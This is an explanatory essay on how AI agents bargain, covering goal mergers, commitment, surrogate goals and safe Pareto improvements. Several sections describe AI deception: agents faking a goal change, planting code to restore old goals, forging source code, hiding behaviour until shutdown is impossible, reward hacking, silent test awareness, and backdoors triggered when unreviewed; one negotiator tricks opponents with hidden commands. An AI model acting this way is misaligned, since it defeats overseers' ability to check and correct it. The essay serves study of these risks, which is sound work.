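All of these effects are small. Together, warmth and dominance explain about 1 per cent or less of the variation in what agents earned. The competition also tested a negotiating style, which is much weaker than a commitment, because an agent told to be firm can still take $50 at the last minute. So the results show that sounding tough did little to prevent agreement, but they don't show that fixed demands are harmless.

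Language models may also be a poor guide to future AI negotiators. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) reports a tournament in which language models competed for scarce goods against several other kinds of negotiating program. The language models lost to the two strongest programs in the large majority of comparisons.

In an earlier analysis of about 120,000 negotiations from the MIT competition, the agent with the best combined results had instructions to decide in advance when it would walk away and to keep its strategy hidden. It reached a deal 81 per cent of the time, one of the highest rates, and claimed more value than 93 per cent of its competitors. It did well while keeping its limit private, whereas Schelling's bargainers had to show their limits to benefit from them. The agent that claimed the most value used hidden commands to trick its opponents into revealing their limits,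 then pressed them whenever they offered less than those limits allowed.

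## Proving what an agent wants and that it will stay that way

An agent that keeps its limit secret can still avoid a bad deal, but a secret limit won't make anyone else concede. The "eighty percent" agent gets its $80 only if the other agent can see that it would refuse anything less. A merger depends even more on proof, because an agent that has changed its goal is easily exploited by one that has only pretended to.

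Suppose the paperclip and thumbtack AIs, each again with half of the two resources, agree to rewrite themselves to value both products equally. The thumbtack AI does so, and uses its half to make 100 paperclips and 100 thumbtacks. The paperclip AI secretly keeps its old goal and makes 150 paperclips from its own half. There are now 250 paperclips, 50 more than an honest merger would have produced, but only 100 thumbtacks, fewer than the 150 the thumbtack AI could have made under a plain treaty.

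Miller and colleagues think the temptation to pretend to change goals is general. A real change will sometimes make an AI act against its old goal, so a successful pretence serves the old goal better. Other agents can work this out too, and will look for evidence that is hard to fake. Miller and colleagues therefore expect many kinds of AI to look for ways to make a change believable, and perhaps to settle on goals that others can easily check in their code.

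### Behaviour, code and forged code

An agent's behaviour reveals some of what it wants. It can mislead observers by acting against its own interests, but it then has to give up some of what it wants, and Miller and colleagues think an AI spread across light-years would find such deception especially hard to coordinate. They suggest that an AI that had become the most powerful agent in the solar system might choose how to treat life on Earth partly based on what other AIs it met later would infer from that choice.

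Programmers can't tell from an AI's behaviour whether it cares about them or is waiting until they can no longer switch it off. When the programmers in Miller and colleagues' story raise this worry, the paperclip-making AI rewrites its code to make its goal easier for them to read.

Game theorists have used the prisoner's dilemma to study how much players can prove by showing each other their code. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz let each player submit a program that could read the other's. If both players submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, both programs cooperate, and a player who submits anything else meets defection. But even one extra space in the code makes the programs defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz,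 Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses mathematical logic to design programs that can cooperate even when their code differs. Their cooperation depends on what the other player's program will do and requires no information about what that player wants.

A real AI would face a problem that these games assume away. A stranger could send it friendly source code that has nothing to do with the code the stranger is running. Di Giovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, identify this as an obstacle to their own proposal for AIs that read one another's code. Some people in online discussions go further and argue that as agents become more advanced, they can prove less to each other because they also become better at forgery.

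Even genuine code can be hard to interpret. Rice's theorem rules out any general method for telling what every possible program will do. But an agent can write its own code in a form that is easy to prove things about, so the theorem is mainly a problem for agents not designed for inspection.

### An evaluator or a new machine

Even an honest agent may not want to show a rival all its code, which could reveal its plans and weaknesses. Miller and colleagues suggest that a community of AIs could submit their code to a program that discloses only their utility functions. Everyone would have to trust this program, and it would have to find a utility function in the code. An AI could still cheat by submitting code that it doesn't run.

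ARIA, a British research funding agency, describes two technologies that might help an agent prove its goals. One is cryptography that can compute on data while keeping it private, though it isn't yet practical for many uses. The other is secure chips that use a hidden key to prove they are genuine. Such a chip could also prove what code it was running, but not what the AI was running on other machines.

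Dai didn't explain why two AIs would find it easier to check a new AI that they build together than one that already exists, but the reason is probably that they can insist on a design both understand and build it where both can watch. Neither then has to take the other's word for what is on the machine. They also don't need to know each other's real goals, as long as each hands over everything it owns and shuts down.

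The objection about forged code is therefore much weaker, though a cleverer partner could still propose a design with a flaw that the other wouldn't spot. The advantage also doesn't apply to Dai's other version of a merger, in which existing AIs rewrite themselves and need a trusted third party to check the result. Dai noticed that this requirement could stop the process early, because if AIs merged into ever larger groups until only two were left, no third party would remain.

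Joint construction also depends on the builders knowing what they are building. Today's developers train a network and then test it to see what they have made. Two parties could agree on all the training data, watch every step and still not know what the finished network wanted. They would have to examine it much as they would an existing AI, although both would have full access to it.

### A goal that changes back

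A check can establish only what an agent wants at the time. Miller and colleagues describe how an agent could pass one and still cheat. Before changing its goal, the agent hides something like a computer virus near its code, which will restore the old goal after a while. It then really adopts the new goal, so even a close examination will find that goal sincere. The virus will later act against the agent's own wishes.

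An agent whose goals have changed has a reason to help its partners search for anything its earlier self planted to restore the old ones. In Miller and colleagues' story, the paperclip maker has come to care about humanity and has no memory of planting a virus. But its earlier self could have given it false memories, so it spends considerable computing power looking for one. It briefly considers destroying itself to make sure it never turns back into a paperclip maximiser, then decides that the risk is too small to justify it.

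An agent searching itself for a virus planted by its earlier self probably has the advantage if it has become much more intelligent since it changed. An agent that was already very capable when it changed is more dangerous, because it could have designed the virus knowing how its later self would search. A jointly built AI has no earlier self, but each of its builders has a similar motive to hide a switch in it.

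Miller and colleagues point out that changing a goal is less worthwhile if the goal might later revert, because the agent has to spend resources on precautions and gains less trust from the change.

### Two changes in a row

An agent can also lose its goal without any trickery. The paperclip maker that merged with a thumbtack maker later agreed to hate paperclips, because it judged the second change by the shared goal rather than its original one. Miller and colleagues propose that whenever an AI changes its goal, it add a clause to the new one that imposes a massive penalty for any later change that would leave it worse off by the goal it is giving up. Each new change then has to be worthwhile by every goal the AI has ever had, so the paperclip maker would have refused to start hating paperclips.

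But the clause protects only the agent's own past goals. Suppose the powerful AI instead loves paperclips and hates thumbtacks. As in the earlier example, war would leave 100 of each product, but surrender would now leave 300 paperclips and no thumbtacks. Surrender is worth 150 by the shared goal and 300 by the paperclip maker's original goal, while war is worth 100 by either. The change is better by both goals, so the former paperclip maker gives up on thumbtacks. Its partner, whose own clause protects thumbtacks, has to fight alone. A thumbtack maker that foresaw this would have less reason to merge.

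Miller and colleagues also consider a provision that would make the problem worse. When the paperclip maker first changes its goal, it wants its later self to stay free to do whatever is best for paperclips, so it might limit that later self's desire to add further restrictions, including one that protects thumbtacks. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that partners will trust an agent less if its past goals have made its current goal easier to change.

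The two makers could solve this by adopting the same clause, which allows a later change only if it is better for both paperclips and thumbtacks. Both would then refuse either threat, and an aggressor that could see this would have less reason to make one. But very few changes would qualify. The partners would have to turn down an alliance that meant one fewer paperclip and a thousand more thumbtacks, and they would go to war even when their shared goal favoured giving in.

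A lasting merger therefore needs a goal that stays more or less fixed afterwards. The partners have to be flexible enough to adopt the merged goal, then prove that they are no longer flexible. They can't rely on an agent's ordinary tendency to protect its goal, because Everitt and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover other agents that respond to what the agent wants, and those agents would offer the next merger or make the next threat.

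### Secrets that block a deal

Agents that can prove their goals and bind themselves to a deal may still fail to reach one if they know different things. Di Giovanni and Clifton adapt an example from political science in which two countries dispute a territory. The first offers a split, and the second accepts it or goes to war. The first doesn't know whether the second has a strong army.

Suppose the territory is worth 100 and war costs each country 10. The second country has a 60 per cent chance of winning if its army is strong and a 20 per cent chance if it is weak, so it expects either 50 or 10 from fighting. If the first country thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the army is strong, its best offer is 10. A weak opponent accepts, which leaves the first country with 90, while a strong one fights, which leaves the first country with 30 on average. The first country therefore expects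 75, compared with 50 if it makes an offer that even a strong opponent would accept. So they fight a quarter of the time, although any offer between 50 and 70 would have been better for both than war.

A strong country could avoid this by letting inspectors in. In many situations, when agents can prove good news, others treat silence as bad news, so even agents who stay silent reveal what they know. Economists call this unravelling, and it can hurt an honest agent. In an example from Miller and colleagues, an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid only the surrounding fields if they aren't sure. An AI that everyone knows can't lie will announce that its castle is strong whenever it is. Silence then reveals a weak castle, so the AI loses its castle half the time. If everyone knows that the AI can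 lie, attackers learn nothing from what it says and always raid the fields, which may be a smaller loss on average.

In Di Giovanni and Clifton's example, unravelling fails because inspectors would discover the second country's weak point, which is in one of two places. As long as the first country has to guess which, a sneak attack is too risky. Suppose a well-aimed attack would reduce the second country's payoff by 30. If the second country let the inspectors in, even an offer of 70 would leave it with only 40 after the attack, so if it is strong, it keeps them out and fights.

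Di Giovanni and Clifton propose making disclosure conditional. Each side submits a program that reads the other side's program and reveals its own side's secrets only if the other program will carry out an agreed deal. The first country could commit to giving up 60 if the army proves strong and 10 if it proves weak, and to leaving the weak point alone. A strong country then gets 60 instead of 50, a weak one still gets 10, and the first country averages 77.5 instead of 75.

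They prove that agents with such programs can reach any efficient outcome that gives each agent at least what it could get if the others did their best to punish it. In each case, no agent gains by switching to a different program. The theorem doesn't determine which of these outcomes the agents will choose, so they still have to bargain.

Each program's decision depends on the other's, so two programs could go on simulating each other forever. Di Giovanni and Clifton have each program disclose and cooperate unconditionally with a small probability at each step. A shared random signal makes the programs do this together, which ends the simulations. A cheat can exploit this unconditional cooperation, but if the probability is 1 per cent, it can gain at most about 2 per cent of the largest payoff in the game.

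Showing a rival the program may also reveal the secrets straight away. Agents could keep their secrets in a separate part of the code or place copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies would read each other's code in full but could report only what the programs had decided to do and disclose. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete everything inside it. Both sides would have to trust the box, but it could be much simpler than an AI and so easier to check.

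Di Giovanni and Clifton present this as an ideal that no human institution or AI system could meet at the time of writing. They also doubt that separately trained neural networks could understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinated.

### Reading the goals of today's models

Researchers test whether they can find a model's goals by training a model to have a secret and asking others to discover it. In one such game in 2025, three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger, repeatable test. It uses 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to confess to it. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right.

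The investigator succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time using ordinary conversation. The best tool, which had another AI write many varied texts for the model to continue, raised this to 58 per cent. Tools that examined the model's internals did worse than that tool. The average success rate was 22.2 per cent on the hardest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the strongest training against confessing.

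An agent trying to deceive a bargaining partner would probably resemble that hardest group. The investigator also knew that every model had a secret, while a merger partner would need to establish that there was none. Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each behaviour with a small amount of extra training, which they say may make their models unusually easy to audit. But their investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a more capable one might do better.

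Another approach translates a model's internal activity into plain language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one network to describe this activity in words and another to reconstruct it from the description. They gave the tool to AI agents investigating a model that secretly exploited flaws in the system that had scored its answers during training. A minority of the agents discovered this motive without seeing the model's training data. AI Beat (2026) puts the success rate at 12–15 per cent, compared with under 3 per cent for other methods of reading a model's internals.

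The descriptions also contain false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions' claims about the text the model was reading, and found that the general theme was more reliable than the details. Nobody can check claims about what a model wants in the same way. The rate of false claims in their study stayed roughly constant as training improved the tool, but *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), which applied the method to three other models, reports that it rose.

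The same tool gives a reason to be careful with behavioural tests, because an AI that can recognise a test could behave well only while being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 during 16 standard evaluations. In 10 of them, more than 5 per cent of the transcripts showed internal signs that the model suspected a test, and in seven of those 10 the model never stated this suspicion.

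The closest work to the problem of a hidden switch is *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026). Kane, Jiao and colleagues trained five models to misbehave only when told that nobody would review their answers. One model, for instance, stopped warning users about obvious dangers when told this. Ten standard methods of provoking the behaviour couldn't distinguish these models from harmless ones.

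Kane and colleagues then trained both kinds of model on examples that openly showed the bad behaviour, but allowed only a small part of each network to change. The models that already had the behaviour learned to show it more readily, and the difference was usually clearest when 3–10 per cent of the network could change. The method also worked on behaviour that nobody had planted. An earlier search had found that the model Qwen3.6 sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. When only 5 per cent of the adjustable numbers could change, training brought this behaviour to 64 per cent of the level that full training produced. The figure was zero for two behaviours that the search hadn't found.

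An inspector using this method doesn't need to know what triggers the behaviour, which is the hard part of finding a hidden switch. But the inspector has to guess which behaviour to look for, and a rival would have to let the inspector retrain its AI. The rival might not need to hand over a copy, because some companies already let customers retrain models without seeing the numbers inside them. Kane and colleagues think such services could be adapted for audits, but they haven't yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

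## Small goal changes that make threats less costly

A merger requires an agent to prove that it has a whole new goal, and a fixed demand puts the entire deal at risk. An agent that mainly wants to lose less when others threaten it can make a much smaller change. It keeps its original goal and adds a second one about something that doesn't matter, hoping others will threaten that instead.

The researcher Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea of surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a web page from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AIs. The term comes from Tobias Baumann's 2017 blog post *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. In Baumann's example, Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, so Bob can extort money by threatening to kill her. She changes her utility function so that she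 also cares strongly about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere, and if she refuses to pay and he makes it, she is still alive.

### A threat that destroys nothing of value

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that is easier to quantify. A rival tells a shop's AI agent that it will spend $100 on advertising against the shop unless the shop leaves the local market. The shop's owner has made the agent care as much about the rival burning $100 of its own money as about the advertising, so the rival can threaten to burn the money instead.

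Suppose the market is worth $300 to whoever has it, the advertising would cost the shop $500, and carrying out either threat would cost the rival $100. The agent gives in 60 per cent of the time, and the rival carries out its threat whenever the agent refuses. If the rival threatens to advertise, the shop loses 0.6 × 300 + 0.4 × 500 = $380 on average, and the rival gains 0.6 × 300 − 0.4 × 100 = $140. If the rival instead threatens to burn money, which the agent sees as a disaster, it still gains $140, but the shop loses only 0.6 × 300 = $180 because the burning itself costs the owner nothing.

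With these numbers the rival has no reason to prefer one threat to the other. The owner can make the threat to burn money more profitable by having the agent react to $95 being burned as it would to $100 of hostile advertising. The rival then gains $142 by threatening to burn money and $140 by threatening to advertise.

The added goal needs careful design. Baumann chose an odd sphere because nobody makes one by accident, so Alice doesn't have to guard against it. Preventing murder would be a bad choice, since Bob could attack both of her goals with a single death threat. Baumann also suggests making the harm grow with the size of the sphere. A threatener who wants more leverage can then threaten to make a bigger sphere instead of also threatening Alice's life.

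### Replacing the fight but keeping the result

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) turned the idea into a general theory in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves every side at least as well off, whatever their original strategies. In their example, Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert with oil, and each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand it. By default both commissions would send the army, because an armed country easily beats an unarmed one. If both demand the desert, they fight a devastating war.

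The two parliaments could instead tell their commissions to leave the army at home, but to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were a war. Aliceland's payoff comes first in each pair:

| Who demands the desert | With armies | Without armies | What the commissions are told to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| Only Aliceland | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
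| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. Whoever would have won the desert still wins it, but what would have been a war is now a harmless quarrel. Each parliament has to give its instruction on the condition that the other gives the same one. Otherwise, one country could send its army against an unarmed neighbour.

To state this formally, let Π(G) be whatever outcome the representatives would reach in a game G. A new game G′ is a safe Pareto improvement on G if, for every side i,

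uᵢ(Π(G′)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(G)) with certainty.

Here uᵢ is the side's original utility function, not the one it gave its representative. The parliaments don't need to know Π(G) to see that the new instructions can't leave them worse off. If each commission demanded the desert a quarter of the time, for instance, war would break out one time in 16, and the new instructions would raise each country's average from 0.75 to 1.

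Oesterheld and Conitzer need two assumptions. The first is that representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that removing such options doesn't change how they play. The second is that representatives play games with the same structure in the same way. The second is more doubtful, because people often respond to labels and context as well as payoffs. For example, a commission might demand the desert more readily if it knew that nobody would die, even if the penalty for a clash were the same.

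Two sides can avoid a war without agreeing on what is fair. Kokotajlo's two AIs, which went to war over different standards of fairness, could have kept their standards and agreed to simulate the war and honour the result. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda lists simulated conflict alongside surrogate goals among its main examples. With either method, each side makes the same demands as before, so neither gains or loses bargaining power. Softening one side's demands to reduce conflict would make that side easier to exploit.

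### Compared with never giving in

The shop's agent could instead commit to refusing every threat. If the rival saw this commitment in time and believed it, the rival would make no threat, and the shop would lose nothing instead of the $180 it loses with a surrogate goal. But if the rival had already committed to carrying out the threat, the shop would lose $500. With these numbers, refusing does better only if it prevents the threat more than 64 per cent of the time.

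Refusing also costs the rival the $140 it expected to gain. Baumann worries that threateners would punish agents that commit to refusing, to discourage others, and would target what those agents originally cared about. A surrogate goal leaves the threatener no worse off, so it gives no reason for punishment. Baumann suggests adopting one before trying any tougher measure, so that retaliation against that measure is also harmless.

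A policy of refusal also requires the agent to decide which demands count as blackmail, whereas a surrogate goal only requires it to treat two kinds of threat alike. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues add that the owner doesn't need to judge whether the rival is likely to make a threat, which would be necessary before offering the rival money to stay away.

### Promises that others can check afterwards

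The rival still has to believe that the agent cares about burned money, and proving what an AI wants is hard. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, look for improvements that need no such proof. They study promises about actions, which an observer can check. Courts can enforce these promises, and a side that breaks one can lose its reputation.

In the main example, two countries dispute part of a seaway opened by melting ice. Each can send its navy or just announce a claim. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both just announce claims, they get 2 each, and if both send their navies, they get −10 each. Their combined payoff would be higher if each claimed the whole seaway, one with its navy and the other by announcement, for payoffs of 8 and −1. Neither country would choose this by default.

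Sauerberg and Oesterheld have the countries play the game on paper first. Each secretly writes "navy" or "announce", and they reveal their notes together. The notes matter only because the countries have promised to act on them. If only one country wrote "navy", they hold a lottery that gives that country a two-thirds chance of getting 8 while the other gets −1, and a one-third chance of the reverse. The country that wrote "navy" gets 5 on average, the same as before, and the other gets 2 instead of 0.

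Every payoff v in the original dispute becomes 0.6v + 2 on paper. The new game has the same structure, so the countries should play it the same way. Every outcome is at least as good for both. The published payoff when both write "navy" is −5.5, but the formula gives −4. The countries could produce −4 with an even lottery between joint control and a real naval war. The drawback compared with a surrogate goal is that they would have to fight the war if the lottery selected it.

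The method doesn't require delegating to an AI or inspecting anyone's goals, so governments and companies could use it themselves. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider agents that can reveal what they would have done by default. These agents can find a safe improvement whenever one of the outcomes they might have reached is inefficient.

### Surrogate goals in language models

In April 2026, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues published the first experiments on giving surrogate goals to AI agents. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. It threatens either to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant or to burn the same amount of its own money. A model with a working surrogate goal should be equally likely to give in to either threat.

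They compared several ways of producing this behaviour:

- **Prompting:** instructions explain surrogate goals and tell the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning:** further training teaches the model to answer threats to burn money as it would answer the matching ordinary threats.
- **Three steps:** one request asks the model whether the scenario contains a threat to burn money, a second has it rewrite that threat as an ordinary one, and a third asks for a response to the rewritten version.
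- **Three steps with a trained translator:** the same procedure, with extra training for the rewriting step.

The three requests are separate so that the model isn't told, before it decides, that the original threat was harmless. If it were told, it might be less likely to give in.

The researchers sampled 20 responses per scenario and measured the gap between the two probabilities of giving in. Fine-tuning gave the closest match, the three-step method came a close second, and prompting did much worse. The scores are squared gaps rather than success rates, so a score of 0.001 means a typical difference of about 3 percentage points. The three-step result for GPT-3.5 is weak because the model refused to rewrite so many threats that the method produced answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

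The added goal should also leave the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged. An agent that hates money being burned might waste effort campaigning against an artist who burns banknotes. The researchers tested this with 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. The three-step method changed the models' choices by at most 1–5 per cent, depending on the model. Prompting changed them by a little over 5 per cent when the models could reason first and by more than 10 per cent when they couldn't. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9 per cent.

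Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on scores in standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. Prompting made Claude 3 Opus much worse on some tests, mostly because it refused to answer more often, but did not lower GPT-4's scores. The researchers favour the three-step method overall because it matched the intended behaviour almost as well as fine-tuning and had the fewest side effects.

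These experiments tested only how targets respond to threats, so they don't show whether a threatener would switch to burning money. The models could only give in or refuse, and every harmless threat came with an obvious ordinary equivalent. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as one to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, so the researchers had to tell the models not to. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and newer ones may need less instruction.

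### How often an improvement exists

The desert and the seaway are convenient examples. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) measured how often such improvements exist in 350,000 two-player games with three to nine options per player and random payoffs between 0 and 1.

Giving representatives different utility functions, as the two parliaments did, produced a safe improvement in 6.4 per cent of the games. Playing on paper beforehand produced one in 9.0 per cent, or in 46.3 per cent if the players could also promise to pay each other depending on the result. Averaged over all games, counting those with no improvement as zero, the players' combined payoff rose by 0.04 with changed utility functions and by 0.15 with paper games and payments. Among only the games that had an improvement, the average gains work out to about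 0.65 and 0.33 respectively, so changing utility functions seldom helped but made a large difference when it did.

In 71 per cent of the cases that make up the 46.3 per cent figure, only one player could gain, while the other lost nothing. When both could gain, they usually preferred different improvements, which gave them something new to bargain over. With changed utility functions, they almost always preferred the same one.

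Random games are also a poor model of extortion because they don't contain an option like burning money, which leaves the threatener as badly off as a real attack would but doesn't harm the victim. An agent with a surrogate goal chooses such an option on purpose, so 6.4 per cent may be too low an estimate for real threats.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also describe a scheme that works in almost any game where the players' combined payoff isn't fixed, as long as an outsider is willing to bet on the result. In a version of chicken, each driver gets −9 if neither swerves and 3 if both do. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. Under the scheme, the drivers first write down their choices. If both write that they won't swerve, they both swerve anyway to avoid the crash, collect 3 each and pay the outsider 12 each, which leaves them at −9 as before. In equilibrium this happens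 one time in 36, so the outsider should be willing to pay up to 24/36, or two thirds, in advance for the promise of those payments. The drivers keep that money whatever happens.

### Getting the threatener to go along

A surrogate goal works only if the threatener believes the agent has it. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann notes that observers learn what an agent wants largely by watching what it does. An agent that never acts to prevent platinum spheres looks as if it doesn't care about them, but using resources to prevent them would hurt its original goal. Alice also has a reason to keep quiet about the surrogate goal once she has adopted it, because she then doesn't want anyone to threaten her with spheres. Baumann therefore suggests announcing the change before making it, or building the surrogate goal into an AI from the start.

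Her new self might also want to delete the surrogate goal, or adopt another surrogate goal to deflect threats against the first. The goal has to stay fixed after the change, as it does after a merger.

A threatener that believes in the surrogate goal may still prefer the original target. Suppose the shop's rival has a friend in advertising and can run the $100 campaign for $80, but the shop doesn't know this. Burning $100 would cost the rival $20 more than advertising, so the rival threatens to advertise. The shop could make its agent react just as strongly to $75 being burned. This rival would then threaten to burn money instead, but every other rival would also have a cheaper threat. Baumann (2019) models this kind of uncertainty in *Surrogate goals and private information*. The more the threatener knows that the target doesn't, the more the target has to concede to be sure of redirecting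 the threat to the surrogate goal.

Making conflict less harmful can also make agents bolder. Suppose that, by default, Bobbesia would have demanded the desert and Aliceland would have backed down, giving Bobbesia a payoff of 2. Once Aliceland knows there will be no war, it might appoint a commission that always makes demands. Both countries then get 1, and Bobbesia is worse off than if it had never agreed to the change. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects agents to accept such arrangements only if joining doesn't lead the other side to demand more. Its researchers haven't settled on the exact condition. One version requires an agent to make the same demands whether or not its counterpart joins. A stricter version requires the agent to make the demands it would have made if it had known in advance that its counterpart wouldn't join.

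*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) offers a partial solution called renegotiation. Each agent submits a program that bargains as it otherwise would but proposes a fallback if the demands clash. An agent accepts only fallbacks that give the other side no more than it would have got by surrendering completely, so the other side gains nothing by provoking a clash. Under certain assumptions, each agent will choose such a program, and none will end up worse off than if it had surrendered. For example, two agents each committed to demanding $80 out of $100 would get at least $20 each instead of nothing.

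The result assumes that the agents commit simultaneously, that each can verify how the other's program would have responded to different programs, and that neither expects that agents who refuse to renegotiate will bargain harder against it. These assumptions are demanding, and the Center on Long-Term Risk is trying to find out which of them are necessary.

### Commitments made too early

The $20 fallback wouldn't help two "eighty percent" agents, since each would rather have nothing than $20. If they had merely promised to demand $80 and still wanted dollars, both could have gained from the fallback. An agent that changes its goal to bargain harder may therefore rule out a safe improvement it would once have accepted.

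The order of commitments also matters for surrogate goals. If an agent adopts a surrogate goal before deciding how hard to bargain, it still wants to avoid the threats it will face when it makes that decision. An owner who sets the demands first, knowing that the threats will be harmless, has less reason for restraint. But the pressure to commit before a rival does could leave no time to get the order right.

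Developers could also block the method by accident. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines a company that sensibly forbids its AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed the humans, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The group suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans, but an exception that lets an AI edit its own values would need very careful wording.

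The Center plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, and to argue to AI companies that they should keep these options open. It also plans to have AI research assistants do some of the theoretical work, although it has found that current models mostly reason poorly about the subject.

### Who still gets what

None of this makes extortion unprofitable. The shop with a surrogate goal still loses its market 60 per cent of the time, and the rival can use what it gains to threaten someone else. Baumann accepts this limit and proposes combining surrogate goals with other defences.

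The same is true of ordinary bargaining. In the renegotiated $100 split, two agents that each demand $80 might get only $20 apiece, whereas two that each asked for half would get $50. If only one demands $80 and the other gives in, there is no conflict to renegotiate and the split stays at $80–$20. An agent that wants a larger share still has the same reasons to make a fixed demand, and now has less to lose if the other side makes one too.

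## Which preferences survive in a population of bargainers

An agent that always demands $80 gets $80 from an agent that gives way and nothing from another agent that demands $80. Its average return therefore depends on how common each kind of agent is, which can change. If agents that demand $80 prosper, others may imitate them, and agents that demand $80 will then meet each other more often.

Economists study how preferences spread in a population with the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari pioneered in 1992. In these models, agents meet in pairs and act on their own preferences. Their actions determine each agent's material payoff, such as money or offspring, and the preferences that earn more become more common. An agent need not care about the payoff that makes its preferences spread. For example, an agent that hates unfair deals rejects them because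 it hates them, but the hatred spreads only if agents that have it earn more than agents that don't.

Preferences can spread without biological reproduction. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) point out in *What to maximize if you must* that people may imitate successful individuals, or successful individuals may take part in more transactions. Miller and colleagues' AI rewrote its goal because it foresaw how others would respond, but in these models a useful preference can arise by accident and spread because it benefits those who hold it.

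### Why profit-seekers don't take over

Heifetz and colleagues prove that in almost every game where agents can see each other's preferences, those that want only their material payoff need not win in the end. Economists have long argued the opposite to justify treating firms as profit-maximisers, on the grounds that firms that don't maximise profit should go out of business.

Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make, and the price in dollars is 12 minus the total number of units they sell. If both want only profit, each sells 4 units at $4 and makes $16. Now suppose one firm also enjoys selling for its own sake, as if each sale brought it an extra $3. It sells 6 units. The other firm expects this and cuts back to 3, so the price is $3. The firm that enjoys selling makes $18 in profit, and the one that wants only profit makes $9.

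A much weaker taste for selling, worth 30 cents a sale, would also raise the firm's profit. The firm would sell slightly too much, which would cost it about 2 cents if its rival didn't react. But the rival sells less in response, which is worth about 40 cents to the firm. Heifetz and colleagues show that this pattern is general. A slight departure from profit-seeking barely lowers an agent's payoff directly, because the agent's behaviour stays close to its best choice, while the other side's reaction usually has a larger effect on that payoff. Some departure therefore benefits the agent in almost every game. For the same reason, an owner can usually gain by sending a representative with different preferences.

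A taste for selling can help one firm but hurt both when they share it. Without it, each firm makes $16. If both enjoy each sale as much as an extra $3, each sells 5 units at $2 and makes $10. If evolution could change only the strength of this taste, it would settle at $2.40 a sale, and each firm would make $11.52.

The preference that gives an agent an advantage may be altruism in one game and spite in another, so the theorem doesn't favour stubbornness over cooperation. The theorem assumes that agents observe each other's preferences perfectly. When they observe them imperfectly, Heifetz and colleagues offer only one worked example, in which profit-seekers again fail to take over the population.

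### How firm demands spread

Toughness in bargaining can spread the same way as the taste for selling, because opponents who notice it adjust their behaviour. *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining* (Heifetz and Segev, 2004) identifies a class of bargaining rules under which the whole population becomes moderately tough.

*The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (Ellingsen, 1997) models a population of obstinate and adaptable agents. Obstinate agents demand the same share from everyone. Adaptable agents recognise whom they are facing, take whatever an obstinate opponent leaves, and split evenly with each other. When the size of the pie is certain, evolution favours obstinate agents that insist on at least half, and every negotiation ends in an even split.

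Ellingsen wrote in a 1995 working paper that "flexibility attracts greediness." In a population of adaptable agents who meet in pairs to divide $100, each earns $50. A newcomer that insists on $80 gets it from everyone, so agents like it spread. When they make up 60 per cent of the population, they earn an average of 0.4 × 80 = $32, because two of them never reach a deal. Adaptable agents also earn $32 (0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 50). But a newcomer that insisted on $99 would earn 0.4 × 99 = $39.60. Demands therefore keep rising, and more and more meetings end without a deal.

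Agents that insist on exactly half stop this. They get $50 from each other and from adaptable agents, and they refuse anyone greedier. If they make up 60 per cent of the population and the rest are adaptable, an agent that demands $99 again earns $39.60, while everyone else earns $50. If only 40 per cent insisted on half, the greedy agent would earn $59.40 and spread. *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?* (Dawid and Dermietzel, 2004) explains that the even split is stable in this model only if more than half the population insists on it.

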